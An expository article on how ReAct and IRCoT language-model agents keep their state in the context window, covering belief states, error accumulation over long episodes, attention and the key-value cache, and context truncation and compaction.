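# How ReAct and IRCoT agents keep their state in the context, and why it degrades over long episodes

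## What an agent must remember, and what a belief state is

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by running a large language model in a loop. The model writes what to do next, ordinary software does it (searches the web, opens a file, runs a command), and the result returns to the model as text. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or the agent reaches a preset limit. Two well-known designs are ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions, and IRCoT, which alternates reasoning with document retrieval. Both keep track of their progress by adding each new piece of text to the model's input.

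This arrangement works less well on long tasks. *The Context Gathering Decision Process* (Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus, 2026) describes agents that lose track of their original objective, repeat the same queries, and fail to notice that a search has stopped finding anything new. A coding agent, for instance, may keep fetching one file while it alternates between the same two guesses about a bug. The cause could be missing information, information that the model has but does not use, or an accumulation of small mistakes. Telling these causes apart requires a precise idea of what the agent ought to know at each moment, and operations researchers had worked one out decades before language models existed.

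### A function with no memory

A language model is a function from text to text, and calling it does not change it. Each call must therefore include everything the model should take into account. Commercial services work this way too. Anthropic describes the programming interface for its Claude models as stateless by default, so developers resend the whole conversation with every request. This is why a chatbot can seem to remember earlier messages.

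Models read and write text in units called tokens. A token is usually estimated at three quarters of an English word, but newer models split text into smaller pieces. Anthropic equates a million tokens with about 750,000 words on its older models and about 555,000 on its current ones. The context is all the text the model has for one call, and the context window is the largest context it can take. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, calls the window the model's "working memory" and gives its size as a million tokens for the company's current models. The model's reply counts towards the limit, as do the descriptions of its tools and any reasoning it writes before answering.

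A context is like working memory, except that a person's memory carries over from one moment to the next by itself, whereas a program has to assemble the context. That program is called the harness, and it is the ordinary software around the model that builds the context, runs the tool calls and selects what to keep. A step is one pass through the loop, in which the model writes, the harness runs the action, and an observation comes back, such as a page of search results. An episode is one whole run, from receiving the task to stopping. If every thought, action and observation stays in the context word for word, the agent has its full history. At 2,000 tokens a step, a full history fills a million-token window after 500 steps, and the harness must then drop or shorten something.

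### Acting on what cannot be seen

An agent that searches a codebase sees only the fragments it has asked for. Kausik and colleagues treat the whole codebase, database or web as a hidden state that the agent can only sample through its tools. This is called partial observability.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the standard account, which draws together earlier work from operations research. It begins with the example of a robot in an office building, where its wheels sometimes slip and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. If the robot chose its actions from its latest observation alone, it would do the same thing in every place that looks the same, so it needs some memory of what it has done and seen.

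Their formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It defines the possible states of the world, the actions the agent can take and the observations it can receive. It also gives the probability that an action turns one state into another, the probability of each observation in each state, and a reward for each action in each state. Kaelbling and colleagues divide the agent into a state estimator, which estimates the current state of the world, and a policy, which uses that estimate to choose the next action.

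What the estimator keeps is the belief state. In the notation that Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, carry over to language-model agents, it is

b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | h_t)

Here h_t is the history of all actions and observations up to step t, and s_t is the true state of the world at that step. For each possible state s, b_t(s) is the probability that s_t = s given h_t. A single best guess is not enough in general. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, a lost robot should perhaps look for a landmark or ask for directions, and it can only choose to do so if its memory includes how unsure it is.

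For example, a key is equally likely to be in any of three drawers, A, B or C. The agent opens A and finds it empty, then opens B and finds that empty too. Each observation rules out one drawer, and the probabilities of the remaining drawers increase so that they sum to one.

| Lines in the context | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| "A is empty" | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "A is empty", "B is empty" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
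| "B is empty" (the line about A deleted) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

With both lines in its context, the agent can go straight to C. Without the line about A, its belief returns to one half each for A and C. This is correct given the remaining text, so the model has not reasoned badly. It may still waste a step searching A again, and if it must name a drawer immediately, it will be wrong half the time. If the model returns to A with both lines still in the context, the useless action looks the same, but the fault is that the model did not use the information it had.

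Real observations are often less decisive than an empty drawer. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a row of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. Each move goes the wrong way one time in ten. The robot starts out equally likely to be on any of the three ordinary squares, moves east twice, and both times sees that it is not at the goal. Its belief that it is on the rightmost square rises from 0.33 to 0.74. The second observation alone is no more informative than the first. The robot becomes more confident because it also remembers its moves, so the history has to contain actions as well as observations.

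### Why keeping everything is enough in principle

A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything relevant to a given question. For example, to estimate a coin's bias, it is enough to know that 100 tosses gave 63 heads, without knowing their order. A belief state is a sufficient statistic of the agent's history. Once the agent has computed it correctly, no further detail about the past would improve its estimate of the present or increase its expected reward. In the drawer example, "the key is in C, for certain" can replace both earlier lines.

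The full history is also a sufficient statistic, because it leaves nothing out. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, calls it the trivial case. Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-BRACE*, state that the best possible policy for a language-model agent requires either the full history or an equivalent belief state, and that the current observation alone is not enough. So an agent that keeps its full history in the context window has, in principle, the same evidence as an ideal agent in its position.

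The difference lies in when the work gets done. In Hauskrecht's scheme every such summary comes with an update rule, which takes the old summary, the last action and the new observation and returns the new summary. For the full history the rule is to append. For a belief state it is Bayes' rule:

b'(s') = O(s', a, o) · Σ_s T(s, a, s') b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum uses the old belief b and the transition probabilities T to compute how likely each new state s' is after action a. The factor O then weights each s' by how likely the observation o is in that state, and the division makes the results sum to one. This takes some computation at every step, but the result has one entry per possible state however long the episode has lasted. Appending an observation to the context takes almost no work at the time, but the text keeps growing, and the model must work out the current situation from it again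 whenever it acts. That is easy with three drawers but much harder after several hundred observations, when later ones have overturned some of the earlier ones. A sufficient text contains the information the model needs, but a particular model may still fail to extract it.

For language-model agents, the belief state is mostly a standard of comparison, since nobody can list every state that the web or a large codebase might be in. Singh and colleagues note that it is not clear how to write down a probability distribution over open-ended text. In a POMDP, the goal is part of the reward function, which is fixed in advance and separate from the belief. A language-model agent cannot take its goal for granted in this way, because both the goal and the list of what remains to be done are text in the context. Luo and colleagues therefore add two kinds of entry to the belief, one for what the agent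 still has to find out and one for what it still has to accomplish.

### Degradation and ordinary accumulated error

Long episodes fail more often than short ones even when the agent's state does not degrade. If an agent has a constant 1% chance of error at each step, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Nearly two thirds of its 100-step runs will contain at least one error.

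*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a formula. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and the agent never corrects a mistake, it completes t steps with probability p^t. Its success rate falls to a level s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. With 99% accuracy per step, the success rate reaches 50% at about step 69, and with 99.9% accuracy, at about step 693.

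Degradation is a departure from this baseline in which accuracy per step falls as the episode grows. To detect this, Sinha and colleagues count a step as correct if the agent made the right change to its current state, even if that state was already wrong. If they had checked only whether the state was right, one early error would have made every later step count as wrong, and an agent with a constant error rate would have seemed to degrade.

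Most data on agents record only whether a whole task succeeded, and they have proved hard to interpret. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) reanalysed results from the research organisation METR on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, with estimates of how long a human needs for each. A constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of failure per minute of human working time, fitted the results about as well as METR's more complicated curve. Under a constant hazard, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, succeeded half the time on tasks of 59 minutes. A constant hazard predicts that it would succeed 80% of the time at about 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15. Ord offered the constant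 hazard as a baseline for measuring deviations and did not claim that it held exactly.

Ord gave up this view in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new fit to METR's data. The fit used the Weibull distribution, which has an extra parameter, k. The hazard falls as a task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Every model had a k below 1, most of them near 0.6, and humans had a k of about 0.37. On its face, this is the opposite of degradation, because an agent becomes less likely to fail at any given moment the longer it has lasted.

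The inference is invalid for a reason that Ord had already raised in a footnote to the first paper. If half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half carry 10%, the average risk at the first step is 5.5%. By step 50, nearly all the runs on the harder tasks have failed, so the average risk among the surviving runs is 1.1%, although the risk has not changed within any task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved more generally that curves of success against task length, with the shapes that analysts have been fitting, can never rule out a risk per step that rises within each task.

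Repeated runs of the same task give more information. If the hazard is constant, two successes in two attempts at a one-hour task are as likely as one success at a two-hour task. If the hazard rises, the two shorter successes are more likely. When Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older of METR's two data releases, the comparison pointed to a rising hazard for all five frontier models, under assumptions that the data cannot confirm. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Even a clear rise could instead mean that longer tasks are harder for agents minute by minute. Zhao concludes that settling the question requires experiments that run the same task at several lengths.

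Experiments that score single steps avoid most of this difficulty. Sinha and colleagues gave open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters a dictionary that paired words with numbers. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total without reasoning first. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Accuracy on individual turns then fell as the turns went by, which is degradation in the strict sense. Within 15 turns, even the best model's chance of having made no errors dropped below one half.

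Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older models and found that mean accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. This evidence is weaker, because part of the fall may come from earlier mistakes carried forward. In one task, a series of edits to a short string, one wrong edit makes every later result wrong, even if the model carries out the remaining edits correctly.

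Accuracy per step does not necessarily fall as a task gets longer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs and each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A separate model call handles each move, with the strategy in its prompt. The error rate per move stayed almost flat as the number of disks rose. Even a flat error rate must be very low over a million moves, since one error per million would again leave only 37% of runs error-free.

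## How ReAct and IRCoT carry their state in text

ReAct and IRCoT, which both appeared in 2022, build on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Reasoning alone cannot supply a fact the model never learned, and the model may then make one up. ReAct therefore lets the model take actions, such as searches, between reasoning steps. IRCoT uses each sentence of the reasoning as a search query.

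### The ReAct loop

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, begin with an agent that acts without writing any reasoning. At time t it has the context

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

where each o is an observation and each a is an action. A policy π(a_t | c_t) gives the probability of each possible next action. This is the full history, and drawing the right conclusions from it can take a lot of computation. One example comes from ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. The context shows that a certain sink basin does not contain the pepper shaker, yet the agent keeps issuing impossible commands as if it did.

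ReAct enlarges the set of actions. If A is the set of ordinary actions and L is the set of all possible pieces of text, the agent now chooses from

Â = A ∪ L

An action from L is a thought. An ordinary action goes to the environment, which returns an observation. A thought goes nowhere and returns nothing. The harness only adds it to the context:

c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t)

In this notation, t increases with every thought and every action. Researchers normally count a thought, the action after it and the resulting observation as one step. With steps counted that way, the loop runs as follows.

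1. The harness builds the context from a few worked examples, the question, and all the text from earlier steps.
2. The model writes a thought and then an action.
3. If the action is "finish", the loop ends and the harness returns the answer.
4. Otherwise the harness runs the action, appends the thought, the action and the observation to the context, and goes back to the first line.

In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues prompted PaLM-540B, a large Google model, with hand-written examples of the format instead of training it. They used six examples for HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two or more Wikipedia passages. The model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on that page, or finish. The search tool was deliberately weak, returning only the first five sentences of a page, or five similar titles if the page did not exist. On these questions the model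 wrote a thought before every action. In household and shopping tasks, which need many more actions, it chose when to write one.

### Thoughts as notes

A thought doesn't change the world or bring in new evidence about it, so the correct belief state is the same before and after, and an ideal reasoner would gain nothing by writing it. A language model does benefit, because later calls can read a conclusion it has written down instead of deriving it again. Yao and colleagues list several uses for thoughts, including splitting a goal into parts, picking the relevant fact out of a long observation, recording which part of the task is finished, and changing the plan after a failed search.

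In *ReflAct*, Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly a thought affects the action that follows it. They ran the small open model Llama-3.1-8B on 134 ALFWorld tasks and calculated the entropy of its choice of action, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one action and rises as the probability spreads out. Average entropy was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. In one task, the agent had to heat an apple and had just opened the microwave. A thought about heating the apple made the correct action more likely. Inserting a thought about cooling the apple, or an irrelevant one about eating a hot dog, made inappropriate actions more likely, so the thought's content affected the model's choice even when it was wrong or irrelevant.

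That experiment covers only the next action, but notes can affect a run for much longer. In one failed ALFWorld run, Yao and colleagues deleted a false sentence from the agent's 17th entry and added some hints to its 23rd. They didn't change the model or tell it which actions to take, and the agent then completed the task. This is a single example, and the hints contained human knowledge, but it shows that people can edit the agent's state by editing the text.

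A comparison with an agent that wrote no thoughts gives broader evidence. Yao and colleagues built that agent's prompts by removing the thoughts from the same kind of examples.

| Task | Measure | Actions only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | exact answers | 25.7% | 27.4% |
| FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia) | accuracy | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| ALFWorld | success, best prompt | 45% | 71% |
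| WebShop (buying a product to order) | success | 30.1% | 40.0% |

The gain is about two points on the question-answering tasks and much larger on the two interactive tasks. ALFWorld is the longest of the four tasks. A game can have more than 50 locations and take even an expert more than 50 actions. Yao and colleagues saw ALFWorld agents without thoughts fail to break their goals into smaller ones, or lose track of the state of the house. This fits the idea that written thoughts matter more in longer episodes, although the tasks also differ in many other ways.

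The content of the notes matters too. In a further ALFWorld test, thoughts could state only the overall goal and the current subgoal. The agent could no longer write that a subgoal was complete, what should come next, or where an object was likely to be. The best success rate fell from 71% to 53%, and the agent often misjudged which subgoals it had finished. ReAct lets the model record its progress, but the loop does not check whether the model has recorded anything or whether it has recorded the right things.

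### The IRCoT loop

IRCoT stands for interleaved retrieval guided by chain-of-thought. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, designed it for questions where the first search cannot find everything, because the right second query depends on the result of the first. The loop begins with a search that uses the question itself as the query and collects K paragraphs, where K is between 2 and 8. It then alternates between two operations:

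1. Reason: the model receives the paragraphs collected so far, the question, and the sentences of reasoning written so far. It writes the next sentence. If it writes more than one, the harness keeps the first and discards the rest.
2. Retrieve: the harness uses that sentence as a search query and adds up to K more paragraphs to the collection.

IRCoT's loop ends when a sentence contains "answer is:" or when the model has written eight sentences. IRCoT keeps at most 15 retrieved paragraphs, so that they fit into the context along with some worked examples.

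A sentence in IRCoT serves as both a ReAct thought and a ReAct action. It stays in the context as a note and is also used as the search query. The search program, which uses a standard keyword-ranking method called BM25, receives only that sentence. If the model wrote "The company is German" without naming the company, the sentence might be clear from context in a later model call but still be a poor query.

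IRCoT also discards its notes at the end. A separate call, the reader, receives the question and the collected paragraphs and writes its reasoning from scratch. Trivedi and colleagues tried taking the answer directly from the sentences written during the search, and usually got worse results. With GPT-3 on MuSiQue, one of their four question sets, the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 31.5 without the separate reader and 36.5 with it. A likely reason is that the model wrote its early sentences before it had all the paragraphs, whereas the reader has them from the start.

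### One question through both loops

Trivedi and colleagues illustrate their method with the question "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster in the Netherlands. Its Wikipedia page names the manufacturer, Mack Rides, but not the country of manufacture. An agent must first find the company and then look up where it is from.

A ReAct run on this question could go as follows. The observations are shortened, and q, T, A and O stand for the question, thoughts, actions and observations.

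| Step | Thought | Action | Observation | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | q |
| 1 | I need the maker of Lost Gravity, then the maker's country. | search "Lost Gravity" | A steel roller coaster in the Netherlands, made by Mack Rides. | q, T1, A1, O1 |
| 2 | Mack Rides made it. I still need the country of Mack Rides. | search "Mack Rides" | A German company that designs and builds rides. | q, T1, A1, O1, T2, A2, O2 |
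| 3 | Mack Rides is German, so the answer is Germany. | finish "Germany" | – | q, T1, A1, O1, T2, A2, O2, T3, A3 |

After step 1, the agent's belief state should have three parts: the goal is to find the country of manufacture, the manufacturer is Mack Rides, and the home country of Mack Rides is still unknown. No variable stores these parts, so the model has to infer them from q, T1, A1 and O1. It could easily go wrong, because the only country in the observation is the Netherlands. The model writes down the second and third parts in Thought 2, which makes the next action easy to choose.

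By the start of step 3, thought 2 is out of date, because observation 2 has supplied the country of Mack Rides, which the agent needed. A program that kept an explicit list of open questions would have deleted this one, leaving the list empty. The ReAct context keeps both the thought and the observation, so the model has to infer that the observation resolves the need stated in the thought. This is easy after two searches, but after two hundred the context may contain dozens of lines that begin "I still need", most of them about things the agent found long ago.

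The reasoning sentences in the IRCoT run below follow the reasoning that Trivedi and colleagues wrote for this question. P stands for a batch of paragraphs and R for a sentence of reasoning.

| Step | New sentence | What the search adds | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | P0, with a paragraph on Lost Gravity (query: the question) | P0, q |
| 1 | Lost Gravity was manufactured by Mack Rides. | P1, with a paragraph on Mack Rides | P0, P1, q, R1 |
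| 2 | Mack Rides is a German company. | P2, which the answer does not need | P0, P1, P2, q, R1, R2 |
| 3 | So the answer is: Germany. | nothing, because the loop ends | P0, P1, P2, q, R1, R2, R3 |
| Reader | writes new reasoning and the answer | – | P0, P1, P2, q |

The first search finds nothing about the nationality of Mack Rides because the question does not contain the company's name. Sentence 1 supplies the name, and the second search succeeds. The model now has the answer, but sentence 2 triggers another search because the loop searches after every sentence that does not announce an answer. If K is 4, the run ends with up to 12 paragraphs, though it needed only two.

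The IRCoT context doesn't state what is missing. At step 2, the model has to recognize that R1 names a company but the answer to q must be a country, and then write the sentence that connects them. In ReAct, the model can write a thought about what remains to be done, whereas IRCoT's worked examples contain only facts and conclusions.

### What "implicit" means inside the model

In a ReAct agent, one model call acts as both the state estimator and the policy, which Kaelbling and colleagues keep separate. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) explains in POMDP terms that a ReAct-style agent appends every action and observation to its history, and the language model infers the belief state internally while it chooses the next action. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) also treats the agent as having a belief that it updates at each turn,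 but notes that this is an abstraction and does not assume that the model stores a list of probabilities.

What the model does store depends on how it reads text. Current language models are mostly transformers, and a transformer computes three lists of numbers for every token, called its query, key and value. To write the next token, it compares the query of the latest token with the keys of all the tokens so far. The better a key matches, the more weight its token's value gets:

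output_t = Σ_s w_s · v_s, where w_s is proportional to exp(q_t · k_s / √d)

Here q_t is the latest query, k_s and v_s are the key and value of token s, d is the length of the key, and the weights w_s sum to one. This operation is called attention, and the model performs it many times, in parallel and in successive layers. For the model to write "Mack Rides" as its second search in the trace, attention has to combine the word "manufactured" in the question with the company's name in the observation, and give less weight to "Netherlands". The model calculates new weights for each token it writes.

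Repeating all of this for a long context would be wasteful, so the software keeps the keys and values in memory, in a store called the key-value cache. *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) explains that this works because, in these models, the key and value of a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The model can therefore calculate them once and use them at every later step. Suppose an agent adds 2,000 tokens at each of 100 steps. Without a cache, the model would process 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and so on, for a total of 10.1 million. With a cache, it would process each of the 200,000 tokens once.

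The model's cache holds a key and a value for every past token, as *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) describes, and it grows in proportion to the text. It contains no summary of the episode. It doesn't merge the entries for two observations into one conclusion or remove entries that no longer apply. If the software deleted the cache and recalculated it from the text, the model would be in the same position as before.

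The model can still reuse some earlier computation at each step, because the keys and values of a token reflect the text before it and can contain partial conclusions. When the model processes "Mack Rides" in observation 1, it may already encode that this is the company the question is about, and later tokens can use that. But these results stay at the positions where the model computed them. No single place always holds the current state, so the model must find and combine the relevant pieces each time it acts. Limits on how much of this it can do in one pass partly explain why models fail to use text that they can still see.

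Because attention runs only backwards, the model also cannot correct old entries. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (Song, Sun et al., 2025) illustrates this with the sentence "the old man the boat". Most readers first take "the old man" to be a person, until "the boat" shows that "man" is a verb. They can then go back and reinterpret the sentence, but a standard language model has already fixed the keys and values for "old" and "man", and later words cannot change them.

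For an agent, the equivalent is an observation that overturns an earlier one. Suppose the output at step 3 reports that all tests passed, and the agent learns at step 40 that the test program had skipped half of them. The encoding of step 3 doesn't change. The model can still get the answer right, because a token written at step 41 can attend to both observations and combine them. But the old report remains in the context as a plain statement of success, and every later call has to connect it with the correction. A thought that states the correction makes this easier but doesn't remove the old report.

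Song and colleagues built an alternative to standard attention in which part of each token's key changes as more text arrives. It predicted text better than standard attention at every model size they tried. This suggests that fixed keys reduce accuracy somewhat, but the tests did not measure how much they matter to an agent over a long run.

ReAct adds new text at the end of the context, while IRCoT's prompt puts the retrieved paragraphs first, then the question, then the reasoning. New paragraphs in IRCoT therefore go in front of the question and the earlier reasoning sentences, and the model has to process those again. Their new encodings can take the new paragraphs into account, but the wording of the earlier sentences stays the same even if the new paragraphs contradict them. This reprocessing takes extra computation because a cache is valid only up to the first point where the text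 has changed.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, makes each prompt an exact continuation of the previous one so that it can save time by reusing the cache. If the user switches to a different working directory mid-conversation, Codex appends a new message in the same format instead of editing the line that gives the old directory. The harness stores the current directory in an ordinary variable, but the model's context contains both directories, so the model has to infer that the later one applies.

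### From seven steps to a hundred

The early question-answering experiments hardly tested this way of keeping state, because the runs were short. Yao and colleagues stopped ReAct after seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER, since more steps did not improve the results. Only 0.84% of the HotpotQA runs that ended with a correct answer used all seven steps. Even in these short runs, some agents got stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions, which matters more in longer episodes.

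IRCoT's episodes were just as short. With GPT-3, everything, including the worked examples, had to fit into a context of about 8,000 tokens. IRCoT could also reach its limit of 15 paragraphs well before its limit of eight sentences, because if K is 4, the first search and three more can return 16 paragraphs.

Both methods gave useful but moderate gains. On its own, ReAct scored slightly lower than chain-of-thought prompting without tools on HotpotQA (27.4% against 29.4%) and higher on FEVER (60.9% against 56.3%). The best HotpotQA result, 35.1%, came from running ReAct first and taking a majority vote over 21 chains of thought whenever it ran out of steps. IRCoT with GPT-3 found more of the paragraphs needed to answer a question than a single search did, by 11 to 23 percentage points depending on the question set. Answer F1 rose by 7 to 13 points on three of the four sets but did not improve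 on the fourth, where GPT-3 seemed to have already learned much of the material.

The models have changed greatly since then, but the loop has not. *SAAS* (2026) traces today's search agents back to ReAct and IRCoT, through systems that write more flexible queries and browse the open web. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DLLM-Searcher*, report that search agents still mostly follow ReAct, and give its update rule as

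H_n = (H_{n−1}, T_n, A_n, O_n)

The new context H_n is the old context followed by the latest thought, action and observation. This is the 2022 rule in different notation. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) also treats the full history as a standard agent's state, then proposes replacing it with a store of facts.

Codex works the same way on software tasks. When the model asks to run a command, the harness runs it, appends the request and the output to the prompt, and calls the model again. It also appends the model's reasoning, partly in encrypted form, so later calls can use it like a ReAct thought. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it replies to the user. Unlike the original ReAct, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version when it grows too long.

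Episode length has changed most. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent open models in one ReAct harness on 830 difficult research questions. Each search returned up to five extracts of up to 512 tokens each, so one observation could reach about 2,500 tokens, whereas the original ReAct search returned five sentences. The limit was 128 turns, up from seven in the original. The median run of GLM 5.1, the most accurate of the six, made 14 searches and ended with a context of 52,000 tokens. The median run of gpt-oss-120b, the least accurate, made 33 searches and ended with 86,000 tokens. Another model, Tongyi DeepResearch, gave no answer in 38% of its runs, nearly always because its history had outgrown the context window.

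## First explanation: earlier steps are deleted or badly summarised

When an agent's history outgrows the context window, the model cannot accept the next request. The harness can end the episode, which is why Tongyi DeepResearch gave no answer in so many runs, or it can shorten the history and continue. According to the first explanation, shortening causes the degradation because the agent loses track of what it found, ruled out or agreed to once that text is no longer in its input.

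Instead of only appending each step to the context, the harness then has to run a different update:

s_{t+1} = Truncate(s_t + {a_t, o_t})

Here s_t is the context at the start of step t, a_t is the action, including any reasoning before it, and o_t is the observation that follows. Truncate removes part of the text only when the text doesn't fit. Suppose two episodes began differently but their last ten steps are identical. If the harness has deleted everything earlier, the model receives the same context in both and must give the same probabilities to its next action, even if the right actions differ. The shortened history, unlike the full one, is usually not a sufficient statistic. A better model would not help, because reasoning can't recover a fact that the remaining text neither states nor implies. The agent can recover such a fact only by observing it again or by reading a copy stored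 somewhere else.

### How soon the window fills

Suppose the window holds 8,000 tokens, about what IRCoT had with GPT-3. The prompt, including the task, takes 1,000 tokens, and the harness reserves 500 for the model's output, which leaves 6,500 for the history. If each step adds 600 tokens, ten steps take 6,000 and fit. Eleven would take 6,600, so the harness deletes the first step to make room for the eleventh, and from then on the history holds only the latest ten steps.

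In general, the number of whole steps that fit is

k = ⌊(W − P − R) / c⌋

where W is the window, P the prompt, R the reserve for output and c the size of a step. A million-token window holds 1,664 steps of 600 tokens. If each step adds 2,500 tokens, as a large search result can, it holds 399.

Deletion can make an agent repeat itself even if it reasons perfectly. Suppose a key is in one of fifteen drawers, and the agent has opened fourteen of them, one per step and in no particular order, and found them all empty. With its full history, it knows the key is in the unopened drawer. If it keeps only the last ten steps, it sees ten empty drawers, and the other five seem equally likely to hold the key. If it opens a wrong one, that step replaces the oldest one in its history, so there are still five candidates. It will need five more steps on average instead of one, and there is no upper limit.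 The list of empty drawers would survive if the model copied it into every new thought, but ReAct doesn't require this.

### The pinned task and the unpinned instruction

The example assumed that the harness pins the prompt, meaning it never deletes the prompt. If the prompt were treated as just the oldest message, the harness would delete it first. The prompt and eleven steps total 7,600 tokens, but only 7,500 are available, so the agent would lose its task at the eleventh step. Harnesses commonly avoid this. For example, in *Agentic Critical Training* by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), the context consists of the task description, the k most recent pairs of observations and actions, and the current observation.

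An instruction that arrives later has no such protection. Suppose the task is to tidy an inbox, and at step 4 the user adds that the agent must not delete any e-mails without confirmation. The harness stores this as ordinary history. Step 14 pushes out step 4, so when the model writes step 15, its context contains the original task but not the restriction. It may then delete e-mails without confirmation while following all its remaining instructions. The agent can recover a lost search result by searching again, but the user's restriction existed only in the conversation.

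Summaries do not reliably preserve such restrictions either. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test, COMPINT, in which constraints like this one survived about 17% of the time. Most of the models in that test were open-weight and had fairly small context windows. A harness could keep every user message verbatim, but this leaves less room for the rest of the history, and later messages sometimes cancel earlier ones.

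### Six ways to handle a full window

*SmoothAgent* (2026) divides methods of shortening the context into truncation, which discards old content, and summarisation, which replaces it with something shorter. Harness designers choose among at least six rules, and some harnesses combine several.

| Rule | What goes | What stays | What the agent may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the oldest | The earliest text, until the rest fits a token limit | The latest text, and the prompt if pinned | Early findings, decisions and instructions |
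| Keep the last k steps | Every step before the last k | The prompt and k whole steps | The same, after a fixed number of steps |
| Blank old tool results | Observations beyond a certain age | All thoughts and actions, and recent observations | Details that the model never wrote down |
| Discard earlier reasoning | Thoughts from earlier turns | Actions and observations | Conclusions, plans and reasons |
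| End the run | Nothing | The full history | All the work still to do |
| Compact | A stretch of history | A summary of it, and often the latest steps | Whatever the summary omits or misstates |

The first two rules ignore the content of the steps. They differ only when steps vary in size, because a token limit always keeps the retained history within the window, while ten steps might take up 6,000 tokens or 25,000.

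Blanking old tool results, also known as observation masking, saves space because most of an agent's context is tool output. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that observations made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of a software agent. Their harness replaced each old observation with a short placeholder, such as a note that it had omitted eight lines. At that proportion, masking shrinks a 600-token step to about 100 tokens. The 8,000-token window could then hold the last five steps whole and 35 shortened ones, for a total of forty steps instead of ten. The history still grows and will eventually overflow the window, whereas repeated summarising keeps it within a fixed size.

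Discarding an agent's earlier reasoning removes its notes but keeps the rest of the record. Salle and colleagues tested this on PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers. They deleted the reasoning before a model summarised what remained. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did not fall.

### A compaction procedure step by step

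Most current coding agents compact their context. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) describes how Pi, the company's coding agent, does this. A turn here is everything from a user's message to the agent's final reply, which can include many tool calls.

1. At the end of a turn, Pi checks whether the context is close to the window's limit. If a request overflows in the middle of a turn, Pi can compact at once.
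2. It sets aside the most recent messages, up to 20,000 tokens by default, which is roughly 5 to 20 turns. These will stay word for word.
3. It converts all the older messages into one block of text.
4. It sends this block to a model in a separate request. The system prompt describes the model as a summarising assistant instead of a coding expert, and the model need not be the one that does the coding.
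5. The request asks for a structured summary, with sections for the goal, progress and key decisions.
6. Pi adds the summary to the session as plain text. The next context consists of the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the summary, the recent messages and the user's new message.

The user's original request is one of the older messages, so once it passes the 20,000-token mark, only what the summary restates of it remains in the context. Instructions in the project file AGENTS.md are safer because Pi includes that file in every request. Compaction also invalidates the key-value cache from the summary onwards, even for the retained messages.

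Earendil compares a good summary to the briefing that one shift of workers gives the next. In the POMDP model, the summariser acts as a state estimator that runs once every few hundred steps. It must predict what information later steps will need, and nobody checks the summary against the old messages after the harness drops them from the context.

### What the window limit costs

In *ReSum*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the lengths of successful and failed runs by WebSailor-7B, a small search agent with a 32,000-token window. The runs were on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Successful runs generally fitted in the window, while failed runs often exceeded it.

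The deletion account predicts this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence on its own. Harder questions need longer searches and have lower success rates, so failed runs would be longer than successful ones even if the window had no limit. A fair test has to change how the harness handles a full window while keeping the questions the same.

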